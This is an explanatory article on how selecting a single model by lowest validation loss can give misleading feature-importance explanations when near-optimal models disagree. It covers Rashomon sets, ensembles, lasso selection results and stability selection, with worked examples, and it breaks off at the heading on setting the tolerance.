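# Validation loss and explanation: why the best-scoring model can mislead, and what ensembles change

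## Choosing a model by validation loss and then explaining it

In supervised machine learning, a researcher fits a model that predicts an outcome, such as a patient's survival, from input variables called features, such as blood test results. Researchers often also want to know which features matter. To find out, they usually train many candidate models, keep the one that predicts best on data held back from training, and compute a score for each feature on that model. However, other candidates usually predict almost as well, and different features can score highest in them. Statisticians have written about this problem for decades, but most experiments comparing the single best model with an average over many date from 2020 or later.

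### The usual procedure

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) opens with an example that is enough to show the steps, a small public data set on bicycle rentals. The data set has 731 rows, one per day, and 12 features such as temperature, wind speed, season and day of the week. The outcome is the number of rentals that day. Suppose an analyst wants to fit a small neural network to these data.

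1. She sets aside 131 days as a test set and leaves them alone until the end. That leaves 600.
2. She picks the settings to compare, say four combinations of network size and learning rate (the size of each training step). She also fixes a seed, the number that determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights.
3. She cuts the 600 days into five folds of 120. For each setting she trains five times, each time on four folds, and holds out the fifth. This is k-fold cross-validation with k = 5.
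4. After every epoch, meaning one full pass through the training data, she records the validation loss: the model's average error on the held-out fold.
5. With 100 epochs per run she now has 20 training runs and 2,000 recorded losses. Averaging over the folds turns these into 400 numbers, one for each setting and epoch, and she takes the smallest.
6. She retrains on all 600 days with the winning setting and number of epochs, checks the result once on the test set, and computes feature importance on it.

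The search includes the number of epochs because the validation loss typically falls and then rises as the network starts to fit quirks of its training sample, even though the training loss keeps falling. Many analysts save time with early stopping, which halts a run once the validation loss has failed to improve for a preset number of epochs and restores the weights from the best epoch.

Selecting by validation loss yields the best validated model, which is the single model with the lowest validation or cross-validation loss across all settings and training epochs. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, call cross-validation the widely adopted approach to model selection and warn that its guarantees no longer hold when new data come from a different distribution.

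Validation loss is an estimate of expected loss, $R(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, f(X))]$, where $L$ measures the error of one prediction. Part of the expected loss comes from noise that no model can remove. This part, $R^*$, is the lowest expected loss any model could reach, and the rest, $R(f) - R^*$, is the model's excess risk. The analyst doesn't know $R^*$, so she ranks models by validation loss instead. Two models with equal validation loss have the same excess risk, up to sampling error, but the loss doesn't show how either model works.

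### How the scores work

Feature importance is a score for how much an input variable matters to a model, either over a whole data set or for one prediction. A score for one prediction is called an attribution.

Permutation importance covers a whole data set. The analyst shuffles one column, so that each day gets some other day's temperature, and measures how much the error grows. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, which describes a software package for such scores, write it as

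$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(X))],$$

where $\tilde X_j$ is the shuffled feature and $X_{-j}$ stands for all the others. The model itself stays fixed.

Leave-one-feature-out importance (the literature says "leave-one-covariate-out", or LOCO) removes the column and trains again:

$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j = \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f_{-j}(X_{-j}))] - \mathbb{E}[L(Y, \hat f(X))].$$

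On the bicycle data, that means twelve extra models. The method captures only what each feature adds to the rest, so it misses the value of a group of features that can replace one another. *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models* (2024) describes this known weakness.

The other common scores are attributions, which apply to a single row, though analysts often average their absolute values over many rows to score the whole data set. A gradient score is the partial derivative $\partial f / \partial x_j$ at that row, which measures how fast the prediction would change if the feature moved slightly. Integrated gradients, a popular variant, averages that derivative along a straight line from a baseline input to the row and multiplies the average by the feature's change from its baseline value, so a feature whose effect has levelled off still gets a nonzero score.

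LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) makes many slightly altered copies of the row and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. The method adds features one at a time, notes how much the output changes when feature $j$ enters, and averages over all $p!$ possible orders $R$ of the $p$ features:

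$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_R \left[v(S^R \cup \{j\}) - v(S^R)\right],$$

where $S^R$ holds the features that come before $j$. Twelve features have about 479 million orders, so general-purpose software samples them. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give a case simple enough to check by hand. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$, with independent features that average zero, the attributions at the point (1, 1, 1) are 1, 2 and 3.

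SHAP needs a rule for filling in the features it treats as unknown. When features are correlated, the interventional version ignores the correlation, while the observational version takes it into account. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality without using body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, but the observational version gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model uses.

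The choice of importance measure can therefore change how features are ranked even when the model stays the same. Ewald and colleagues trained one random forest (a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees) on the bicycle data, and it explained 90% of the variance in the test data. Permutation and leave-one-feature-out importance both put temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since data collection began among the top six features, but in different orders. Testing whether two models differ in which features matter therefore requires using the same measure for both.

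### The assumption, and where it comes from

Analysts who follow step 6 assume, usually without saying so, that the best predictor is also the best guide to which features matter. The assumption has some basis, because a model that predicts badly has missed something about the process, and what it implies about the features deserves little trust.

"Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (Breiman, 2001) divided statisticians into two groups. The large majority assume a form for the process that generates the data, such as a linear regression, and draw conclusions from the fitted coefficients. A small minority treat the process as unknown and judge a model by its predictions. Breiman objected that the majority's conclusions are about the model's mechanism, not nature's. He wanted them to look at predictive accuracy because higher accuracy is "associated with more reliable information about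 the underlying data mechanism".

Breiman's main evidence was a data set of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 features. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression reduced it to 17.4% and identified features 7 and 11 as important. A random forest reached 12.3% and identified features 12 and 17 instead. Those two were highly correlated and could stand in for each other, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. This is decent evidence that logistic regression had missed the useful features. But nobody knew the true mechanism, so Breiman could check the forest's choice of features only by measuring predictive accuracy again.

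The same paper contains the best-known argument against relying on the single best-scoring model. Breiman considered choosing the best five-variable linear regression out of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 candidates, and generally many of them have an error within 1% of the lowest. He gave three such equations as an illustration. The first and third share only variable 8, and the second shares no variables with either. He also reported training a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and finding 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

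These two arguments apply to accuracy gaps of different sizes. In the hepatitis data, the forest beat logistic regression by five percentage points, which is a large enough gap to be a reason to prefer one account over the other. When equations are within 1% of each other, accuracy gives almost no reason to prefer any of them. Selecting a model by validation loss usually means choosing among models that are this close.

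*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) revisits Breiman's paper nearly 25 years later. Rudin accepts the Rashomon effect but rejects Breiman's separate claim that accurate models have to be complex, because if many different models do well on a noisy problem, some of them are probably simple. Rudin expects the effect to be weaker where the labels contain little noise, as in image recognition.

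### Near-optimal models, Rashomon sets and ensembles

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, asked directly whether the model with the best predictions must give the most accurate interpretation, and turned Breiman's metaphor into a definition. Take a class of models $\mathcal{F}$, a reference model $f_{\text{ref}}$ and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The Rashomon set is

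$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \mathbb{E}\,L(f, Z) \le \mathbb{E}\,L(f_{\text{ref}}, Z) + \epsilon \},$$

where $Z$ is a row of data, features and outcome together. Fisher and colleagues let the reference be any benchmark, for instance a flowchart that a hospital already uses. Here it is the best model, and expected loss gives way to loss measured on a given data set. A near-optimal model is then one whose loss lies within the stated tolerance of the best, and the Rashomon set is all such models in the class. For the bicycle analyst with a 1% tolerance, it contains every network of the kind she considered whose loss is within 1% of the winner's, including those she never trained. A different class, data set or tolerance gives a different set, and the set can be very large.

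Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) define multiplicity more broadly in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, a review of 80 papers. They include any models that perform alike on every criterion the developer cares about, and loss may be only one of these. They class the random seed as an arbitrary choice because a developer usually learns how it affected the model only after training.

An analyst who would rather not pick one model can use an ensemble, which combines several models, usually by averaging. Breiman suggested this as one possible fix. There are two ways to explain an ensemble. Prediction averaging combines the outputs of $M$ models into $\bar f = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m$ and explains $\bar f$ as a single model. Explanation averaging explains each $f_m$ separately and averages the scores.

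### Two aims an explanation can serve

An explanation may aim to describe one model's behaviour or to reveal something about the process that produced the data. Chen and colleagues give an example of each. An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know what that bank's model responded to, rather than facts about lending in general. A cancer biologist wants to know which genes determine a leukaemia patient's response to a drug, and is interested in the model only as a means of finding them. Burk and colleagues add a target between these two, the learning algorithm. Here the aim is to learn how much the models it produces rely on a feature when the training sample varies.

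A score can be right for the first aim and wrong for the second. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 rows with five features and the outcome

$$Y = X_4 + X_5 + X_4 X_5 + \text{noise}.$$

In one purpose-built simulation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ were almost identical to each other and had nothing to do with $Y$, while $X_3$ was almost identical to $X_4$. A linear model with pairwise interactions had a test error of 0.0103, against 0.0189 for a random forest. Noise alone accounts for about 0.01, so the linear model's excess risk was close to zero. Permutation importance nevertheless gave weight to $X_1$ and $X_2$ in the linear model. The fitted equation contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which cancels out as long as the two columns agree. Shuffling one column stops them from agreeing and adds roughly $2 \times 0.36^2 \approx 0.26$ to the squared error, about 25 times the original error. The importance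 scores correctly describe how the linear model behaves on shuffled data, but they are wrong as an account of where $Y$ comes from. The simulation shows that the best predictor can mislead in this way, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

### Stability and correctness

Stability is how much an explanation stays the same when someone retrains the model with another seed, sample or setting. Correctness is how closely it matches the true features or mechanism behind the data. Anyone with enough computing time can measure stability. Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, retrained models on 100 random splits of each data set and compared the top-ranked features. One of their measures divides the number of features two lists share by the number that appear in either, so two top-five lists with four features in common score 4/6, or 0.67. Correctness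 is harder to measure because it requires knowing the true features or mechanism, so much of the evidence on it comes from simulations.

Gan and colleagues also checked whether more accurate methods give more stable feature rankings. On a given data set, they did not in general; the relationship was statistically significant in only two data sets. This counts against using a low loss as a sign that an explanation is stable, but leaves open whether a low loss is a sign that the explanation is correct.

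In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, an explanation can also be stable and wrong. $X_4$ and $X_5$ enter the formula for $Y$ in exactly the same way. If the analyst removes $X_5$ and refits, no other feature can replace it, and the expected squared error of the best possible model rises by about 2. If she removes $X_4$, the new model uses $X_3$ instead, and the error rises by only about 0.02. With thousands of rows, a well-fitted model will reproduce this hundredfold gap under practically any seed or fresh sample. Leave-one-feature-out importance correctly measures what each feature adds to the others, but an analyst who reads the scores as a ranking of what drives $Y$ will wrongly conclude that $X_4$ hardly matters.

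Something similar happens with real data. Gan and colleagues ran clustering methods on compressed versions of a breast cancer data set with five known classes. The groupings were moderately stable from one run to the next, but every method scored zero for recovering the classes.

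## Why nearly equal losses can hide different explanations

A data set with two nearly identical features, only one of which matters, shows how the model with the lowest validation loss can give the wrong explanation. This example is small enough to work through by hand.

### Two features that almost coincide

Suppose an outcome follows

$$y = x_1 + \varepsilon,$$

where $x_1$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ are independent normal variables with mean zero and variance 1. The data also contain a second feature, $x_2$, with the same mean and variance and a correlation of 0.99 with $x_1$. It plays no part in the formula. A heating system that responds to one of two thermometers on the same wall would produce data roughly like this.

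Model A's prediction of $y$ is $x_1$, and model B's is $x_2$. Model A's error is the noise $\varepsilon$ alone, so its expected squared loss is 1. Model B's error is $\varepsilon + (x_1 - x_2)$. The variance of $x_1 - x_2$ is $1 + 1 - 2(0.99) = 0.02$, so model B's loss is 1.02. Moving all the weight from $x_1$ to $x_2$ adds only 0.02 to the loss, but it reverses the explanation. The gradient scores for the two features are 1 and 0 in model A, and 0 and 1 in model B. Permutation importance gives 2 and 0 in model A, and 0 and 1.98 in model B. Both sets of scores describe their own model correctly, but only model A's scores correctly describe how $y$ depends on the two features.

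Now suppose an analyst compares the two models on a validation set. On a single row, model B's squared error exceeds model A's by

$$(x_1 - x_2)^2 + 2\varepsilon(x_1 - x_2).$$

This gap averages 0.02, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. Over 200 rows, the average gap has a standard error of $0.28/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.02$, which is as large as the average itself. Model B scores better when the measured average falls more than one standard error below 0.02, which happens about 16% of the time, so about one analyst in six would name the wrong feature.

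Averaging the two models gives $\bar f = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, with a loss of 1.005. Each feature now has a gradient score of 0.5 and a permutation importance of about 0.5. This explanation stays the same whichever model scores better on the validation set, but it is still wrong because it gives half the credit to a feature that should get none.

The average gives a steadier explanation here, but a less correct one. Choosing the best-scoring model gives $x_1$ the right coefficient 84% of the time and is off by 1 otherwise, for a mean squared error of 0.16. The average is always off by 0.5, for a mean squared error of 0.25. The average has the lower error once the wrong model scores best more than a quarter of the time. With a correlation of 0.999 and the same 200 rows, the wrong model scores best about 38% of the time.

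Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that when near-optimal models disagree in this way, no feature ranking can be faithful (it matches the model), stable (it survives retraining) and complete (it puts every pair of features in order) at once. Suppose one model ranks $x_1$ first and another ranks $x_2$ first. A stable ranking is the same for both models, and a complete one must put one of the two features ahead, so it contradicts one of the models. The researchers also checked their four-line proof by computer. Averaging over many models avoids the contradiction by reporting ties between features that play symmetric roles. Because faithfulness only requires matching the model, the theorem concerns stability and does not establish which feature is correct.

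Even a large gap between two features' attribution scores in one model can arise by chance. Caraker and colleagues analyse gradient boosting, which fits many small decision trees in sequence, each to the errors that remain. Whichever of two correlated features enters first absorbs most of the information they share. In an idealised version, its score is $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the other's, where $\rho$ is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, its score is about 50 times as large, even if chance decided which feature came first. In random forests, which grow their trees independently, the two scores converge instead. Caraker and colleagues also surveyed 77 public data sets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them.

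### Directions in which the loss is flat

The example generalises to any linear model. Let $\delta$ be the vector of differences between a model's coefficients and the best ones, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features. With squared loss, the excess risk is

$$R(f) - R^* = \delta^\top \Sigma\, \delta.$$

In the two-feature example, raising both coefficients by $t$ increases the loss by $3.98t^2$, while raising one and lowering the other by $t$ increases it by only $0.02t^2$, about 200 times less. The data therefore determine the sum of the coefficients quite well but hardly constrain how it splits between the features. With a tolerance of 0.01, which is 1% of model A's loss, the two coefficients can rise or fall together by only 0.05 before a model leaves the Rashomon set, but they can move in opposite directions by 0.71. The set therefore runs from a model with coefficients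 of 0.29 and 0.71 to one with 1.71 and −0.71, in which the irrelevant feature appears to lower the outcome.

The same reasoning works approximately for neural networks and other models with smooth losses. Near a minimum $\theta^*$,

$$R(\theta^* + \delta) \approx R(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Along a direction with curvature $h$, a step of length $t$ costs $\tfrac{1}{2}ht^2$, so a tolerance of $\epsilon$ allows steps of up to $\sqrt{2\epsilon/h}$. The loss has no slope at its minimum, but an importance score usually does have one there, and so it changes in proportion to the step. A direction is dangerous for the explanation when the loss curves little along it and the score changes quickly.

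The allowed step is proportional to the square root of the tolerance, so cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 shortens the step only by a factor of 10.

Some flat directions are harmless. In a network of rectified linear units (a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs), doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change any prediction, or any score that depends only on predictions. Other flat directions cause trouble because they change how the model reaches its predictions while leaving the predictions on the data almost unchanged.

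### The lowest of many noisy losses

The 16% figure applies to a comparison between only two candidates. Suppose the data contain ten stand-ins for $x_1$, each with a correlation of 0.99 with it and otherwise unrelated to one another. Each has about a 16% chance of beating $x_1$ on 200 validation rows, so the chance that at least one does is about 82%. Comparing more models makes this worse. If 100 models have the same expected loss and independent, normally distributed errors in their validation losses, the lowest validation loss will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations below their expected loss. In practice, candidates share validation rows and often resemble each other, which reduces the effect.

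Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated over-fitting in model selection, which means continuing to lower the validation criterion after performance on new data has begun to decline. They generated 1,000 artificial data sets of 64 points each and tuned a classifier on each by four-fold cross-validation. The cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell on average for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

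They then held the training set fixed at 256 points and drew 100 different validation sets of 64 points. Depending on the draw, the winning model ranged from severely under-fitted to severely over-fitted. With validation sets of 256 points, the winning settings clustered more tightly around the best ones and varied mostly along the bottom of a broad valley where the models predicted well. More validation data largely stabilized the predictions but not the settings, as one would expect where the loss is flat.

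Their most relevant experiment for explanation compared two versions of the classifier on 13 benchmark data sets. The simple version has one scale setting for all features. The flexible version has one per feature, so tuning can increase or reduce each feature's influence. This method is called automatic relevance determination, a name that can lead analysts to read the settings as measures of importance. Since the simple version is a special case of the flexible one, the flexible version should do at least as well if tuning works perfectly. But it was significantly better on only one data set, while the simple version was significantly better on most. On the heart disease data, the flexible version had the lower cross-validation criterion (37.0 against 42.6) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). An analyst choosing by that criterion would have picked the worse predictor, along with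 relevance settings that tuning had partly fitted to noise.

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven benchmark studies to see how often the search had replaced an earlier top-scoring setting with one that did worse on test data. About 60% of runs showed no such loss. In about 10%, the final choice did worse than the first setting tried. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved test performance by less than 0.001. The rates varied widely between studies, from almost no runs to more than half.

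So selecting a model by validation loss usually does little harm to prediction, but it can lead to the wrong explanation. In the two-feature example, when the wrong model wins by luck, the loss is 2% higher and the explanation is entirely wrong. Similarly, in simulated neural recordings, the model with the lowest validation loss sometimes has features that the true model lacks.

Cawley and Talbot expected the problem to be worst with little data and many settings to tune. Their suggested remedies include stopping the search early, penalising extreme settings, and averaging over models or settings instead of choosing one.

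### Penalties tuned for prediction keep noise features

Larger validation sets reduce the role of luck, but two results from 2006 show that a problem remains even when the analyst can minimise the true prediction error exactly. Both concern the lasso, a form of linear regression that chooses coefficients $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - x_i^\top b)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |b_j|.$$

The penalty sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso selects features as it fits. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features in the model. Analysts usually choose $\lambda$ by cross-validation and then treat the remaining features as the ones that matter.

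Leng, Lin and Wahba (2006), in *A Note on the Lasso and Related Procedures in Model Selection*, consider two standardised features, normal noise, and a true model that contains only the first feature. If the analyst picks the $\lambda$ with the smallest true prediction error, the lasso selects the first feature alone with probability exactly 1/4, whatever the sample size or the correlation between the features. In the example above, even a lasso tuned perfectly for prediction would therefore return $x_1$ without $x_2$ only a quarter of the time.

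The penalty removes features and shrinks the remaining coefficients at the same time. With two features, the lasso takes the ordinary least-squares estimates and moves both towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. To eliminate the second feature, it must shrink both coefficients by at least the size of that feature's estimate. This is best for prediction only if least squares overestimated the first coefficient by at least that amount. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the two estimation errors, the condition is $\delta_1 \ge |\delta_2|$, which means that $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ and $\delta_1 - \delta_2$ must both be positive. The two errors have equal variance, so their sum and difference are independent, and each is positive half the time. The condition therefore holds with probability $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$.

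With $d$ uncorrelated features and one true one, the probability that the lasso finds the right set falls to $1/(2d)$, or 5% for ten features. For several true features, Leng and colleagues prove that the probability stays below a constant smaller than 1 at every sample size. The proof assumes uncorrelated features, but they also ran simulations with 40, 400 or 4,000 rows and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features. The lasso found the right set in 16% to 27% of runs with two features, and in 9% to 20% with four. More rows did not raise these rates. The lasso was tuned for prediction and did predict well, with about half to two-thirds the error of ordinary least squares.

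Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, reach a stronger conclusion for large numbers of features. They assume normally distributed variables, all independent except for one pair, and predict one member of the pair from all the other variables. The number of variables grows with the sample size, but no faster than some power of it. With the Lasso penalty that minimizes expected prediction error, the probability of selecting the wrong set of features tends to 1, and the selected set includes many noise features.

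A larger penalty can recover the true set, but only under further conditions. The relevant features must be few, and their effects can't be too weak. No feature can be almost fully determined by the others, which excludes correlations approaching 1. The last condition, "neighbourhood stability", limits how closely an irrelevant feature can track the relevant ones.

Both results are about selecting exactly the right set of features, which is a demanding test. In the simulations with 4,000 rows, a noise feature that was selected would typically have had a coefficient of a few hundredths at most, compared with 1 for the true feature in the smaller model, so ranking the features by coefficient size would have been correct. An analyst who treats every selected feature as a discovery will be wrong much more often than one who looks only at the features with the largest coefficients.

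### Predicting well and finding the true model

One might hope that a better selection rule would find the true model and predict as well as possible too. Statisticians studied this question through two older criteria. For a model with $k$ parameters, $n$ rows and maximised log-likelihood $\ell$, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria are

$$\mathrm{AIC} = 2k - 2\ell, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = k\log n - 2\ell,$$

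and the analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. In large samples, AIC behaves like leave-one-out cross-validation. BIC charges more for each parameter once $n$ reaches 8.

BIC is consistent, meaning that if the true model is among the candidates, the probability of choosing it tends to 1 as the sample grows. AIC is not consistent, but it is minimax-rate optimal, meaning that its worst-case prediction error shrinks as fast as any method's can. Yang (2005) proved in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?* that no selection rule can have both properties.

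A regression with one candidate feature shows why. Let the noise and the feature both have variance 1, and let $z$ be the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. AIC keeps the feature if $z^2 > 2$, and BIC keeps it if $z^2 > \log n$, where $n$ is the number of rows. If the true coefficient is zero, AIC keeps the feature about 16% of the time at any sample size, while BIC keeps it 2% of the time with 200 rows and 0.02% with a million.

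BIC's rising threshold makes predictions worse when the feature matters a little. Suppose there are a million rows and the true coefficient is half as large as BIC needs to detect it. BIC drops the feature about 97% of the time, and dropping it adds about $3.5/n$ to the expected squared error. Always keeping the feature would add only $1/n$. The ratio of these two increases grows with $\log n$, without limit. Any consistent rule needs a threshold that rises in this way, so it has the same weakness.

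Kim (2017) lists the theorem's assumptions in seminar slides. The errors are normal with constant variance, and the candidates are linear models. At least one candidate must be nested in a larger one that adds a term unrelated to the rest, and some true function in the smaller model must lie outside every candidate that doesn't contain that model. These conditions are mild. Yang's result also covers Bayesian model averaging, so combining models doesn't automatically remove the conflict.

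Casella and Consonni (2009), in *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction*, object that the proof relies on a peculiar worst case. The true coefficient has to shrink as the sample grows, slowly enough to stay important for prediction but just too fast for the selection rule to detect it. If the coefficient is slightly larger at each sample size, the rule detects it almost every time and the problem disappears. If it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, the usual benchmark for comparing tests, the rule attains the optimal rate. They conclude that one should disregard such sequences when judging selection rules.

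This objection is reasonable for a problem with one or two strong effects. It is less convincing for a data set with thousands of features whose effects range from large to tiny, since some effects will probably fall near the threshold at any sample size. Even so, Yang's theorem is about weak effects and worst cases, so it doesn't imply that the best predictor usually misses the main features.

*Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) offers an index for judging whether the true model is plausibly among the candidates. The analyst uses BIC if it is and AIC if it isn't.

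### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, proposed one of the earliest remedies that combine many fits. They keep the features that a method such as the lasso selects repeatedly on different parts of the data, instead of searching for the single best penalty.

1. Draw a random half of the rows.
2. Run the lasso on that half over a range of penalties, and record which features it selects at each one.
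3. Repeat about 100 times.
4. For each feature and penalty, compute the share of halves in which the lasso selected the feature. Take the highest share over all penalties.
5. Keep the features whose share reaches a threshold $\pi$, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Let $p$ be the number of features, $q$ the average number that the lasso selects on one half across the whole range of penalties, and $V$ the number of noise features that end up in the final set. Then

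$$\mathbb{E}(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}.$$

Under the assumptions below, the lasso selects a given noise feature on one half with probability at most $q/p$. Two halves that share no rows are independent, so the probability of selecting it on both is at most $(q/p)^2$. A feature selected on a share $\pi$ of all halves must be selected on both halves in at least a share $2\pi - 1$ of such pairs. By Markov's inequality, the probability that a noise feature is selected this often is at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi-1)$. Summing over at most $p$ noise features gives the bound.

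With 1,000 features and a threshold of 0.9, an analyst who limits the lasso to about 28 features per half of the data should expect at most one false selection, because $28.3^2/(0.8 \times 1000) \approx 1$. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the maximum expected number of false selections to 4.

The bound needs two assumptions. The selection method must be no more likely to pick noise features than random guessing, and the noise features must be exchangeable, meaning that the method treats them all alike on average. Real noise features often violate the second assumption, since some correlate with relevant features and others don't. Shah and Samworth dropped both assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011), but their bound limits how many features that the base method rarely selects end up in the final set, so it guarantees stability more than correctness.

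Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 bacterial samples with measurements of 4,088 genes and of vitamin B2 production. They kept six genes strongly associated with production intact and shuffled the values of the others across samples to turn them into noise. The cross-validated lasso selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly from the noise. When the researchers also used the randomised lasso, which varies the penalty on each gene at random from run to run, all six stood out.

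That variant matters because resampling alone can't correct a mistake that every fit makes. In another of their simulations, two of 200 features determined the outcome, and a third correlated with both. When those correlations exceeded 0.5, the ordinary lasso always included the third feature, so it would have received every vote in a count over halves of the data. With random penalties, the lasso still chose the two true features almost every time but chose the third much less often.

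Highly correlated features create the opposite problem, because they split the vote. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that when two features are equally good proxies for an unmeasured cause, the lasso tends to pick only one and is equally likely to pick either. With ten such proxies, each gets about a tenth of the votes, so all ten can miss the threshold even if their common cause is the strongest influence on the outcome. In a simulation with 200 rows and ten proxies, many features with weaker effects received more votes than the proxies. Faletto and Bien instead count how often the lasso selects any member of a correlated group. The analyst must know or estimate the groups, and the count doesn't show which member matters. For $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the opening example, 200 rows may not support a more specific conclusion.

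### When a low validation loss is enough

Validation loss is a much better guide when features are hard to substitute for one another and data are plentiful. In the two-feature example, the chance that the wrong model has the lower validation loss is approximately $\Phi\big(-\sqrt{n(1-\rho)/2}\big)$, where $n$ is the number of validation rows and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Correlation | 200 rows | 1,000 rows | 10,000 rows |
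|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 16% | 1.3% | below 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 38% | 24% | 1.3% |

A correlation of 0.9 is high by most standards, yet 200 rows are enough to tell these two models apart. The risk is greater with more candidates, weaker effects or noisier outcomes.

With uncorrelated features of variance 1, the excess risk of a linear model is the sum of the squared errors in its coefficients. An excess risk of 0.01 therefore guarantees that every coefficient is within 0.1 of the truth, but at a correlation of 0.99 it allows errors of 0.71. Resampling also helps less when features are uncorrelated. In Meinshausen and Bühlmann's simulations, stability selection did about as well as the plain lasso with 1,000 independent features, and matched or beat it in all the other designs.

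Checking correlations pair by pair can miss redundancy, because several features together can replace one that none of them resembles. If $x_1$ is almost exactly the sum of ten independent features with equal variance, its correlation with each is only about 0.32, but a model that includes those ten can drop $x_1$ with almost no increase in loss. A more reliable check is to predict each feature from all the others. In a linear model, if feature $j$ has variance 1, dropping it and refitting raises the expected loss by $\beta_j^2(1 - R_j^2)$, where $\beta_j$ is its true coefficient and $R_j^2$ is the share of its variance that the other features explain. If that increase is small compared with the sampling error in the difference between validation losses, a low loss is weak evidence that the feature matters.

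## How many near-optimal models training produces

An analyst can collect near-optimal models by saving the network after each epoch of one training run, retraining with other seeds or settings, or running an algorithm that lists every model in a class whose loss is within the tolerance. These methods can produce anywhere from a handful to a trillion models, but a large count doesn't always mean many different explanations.

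### Epochs, seeds, settings and full enumeration

Saving the model after each epoch takes almost no extra computation. The validation loss changes little near its lowest point, so dozens of saved models from one run can fall within the tolerance. But each epoch starts from the weights that the previous one left, so models from neighbouring epochs share most of the effects of randomness in the run.

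Suppose a feature's score varies between runs with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two epochs of the same run have scores with correlation $r$. The average score over $M$ epochs has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right),$$

which is what one would get from $M/(1+(M-1)r)$ independent runs. With $r = 0.95$, 100 epochs are worth 1.05 runs. Even with $r = 0.5$, they are worth only about two. A total such as the 90,000 models per simulated data set in one simulation study is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many separate runs produced them.

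The closest evidence on real data comes from Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. On three tabular data sets, networks that started from the same weights generally agreed more about the top-ranked features than networks that started from different weights. Networks from different epochs of one run share their initial weights and much of their training history, so they probably agree even more.

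Once the data are fixed, training runs with different seeds are independent of each other, but they still share the training sample and sometimes more. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) uses 50 medical-image networks for each combination of data set and architecture. The networks in each group started from the same pretrained weights except in the last layer, so they probably vary less than networks trained from scratch. Other experiments are larger, including one with 1,000 credit networks.

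Training with different settings produces other near-optimal models, but not all of them. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) illustrates this with a regression fitted to 30 rows using the elastic net, which combines the lasso's penalty with a penalty on squared coefficients. Varying the two penalty settings produced only part of the Rashomon set. Larger penalties pull coefficients towards zero, so this search tends to miss models whose large coefficients of opposite sign cancel out.

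Only full enumeration is guaranteed to find every near-optimal model, and it requires a class with finitely many models. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) describes it as feasible for sparse decision trees and rule sets but generally intractable. The alternatives are to sample near-optimal models, which may miss some, or to search for ones with a particular property, such as less discrimination.

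### Setting the tolerance

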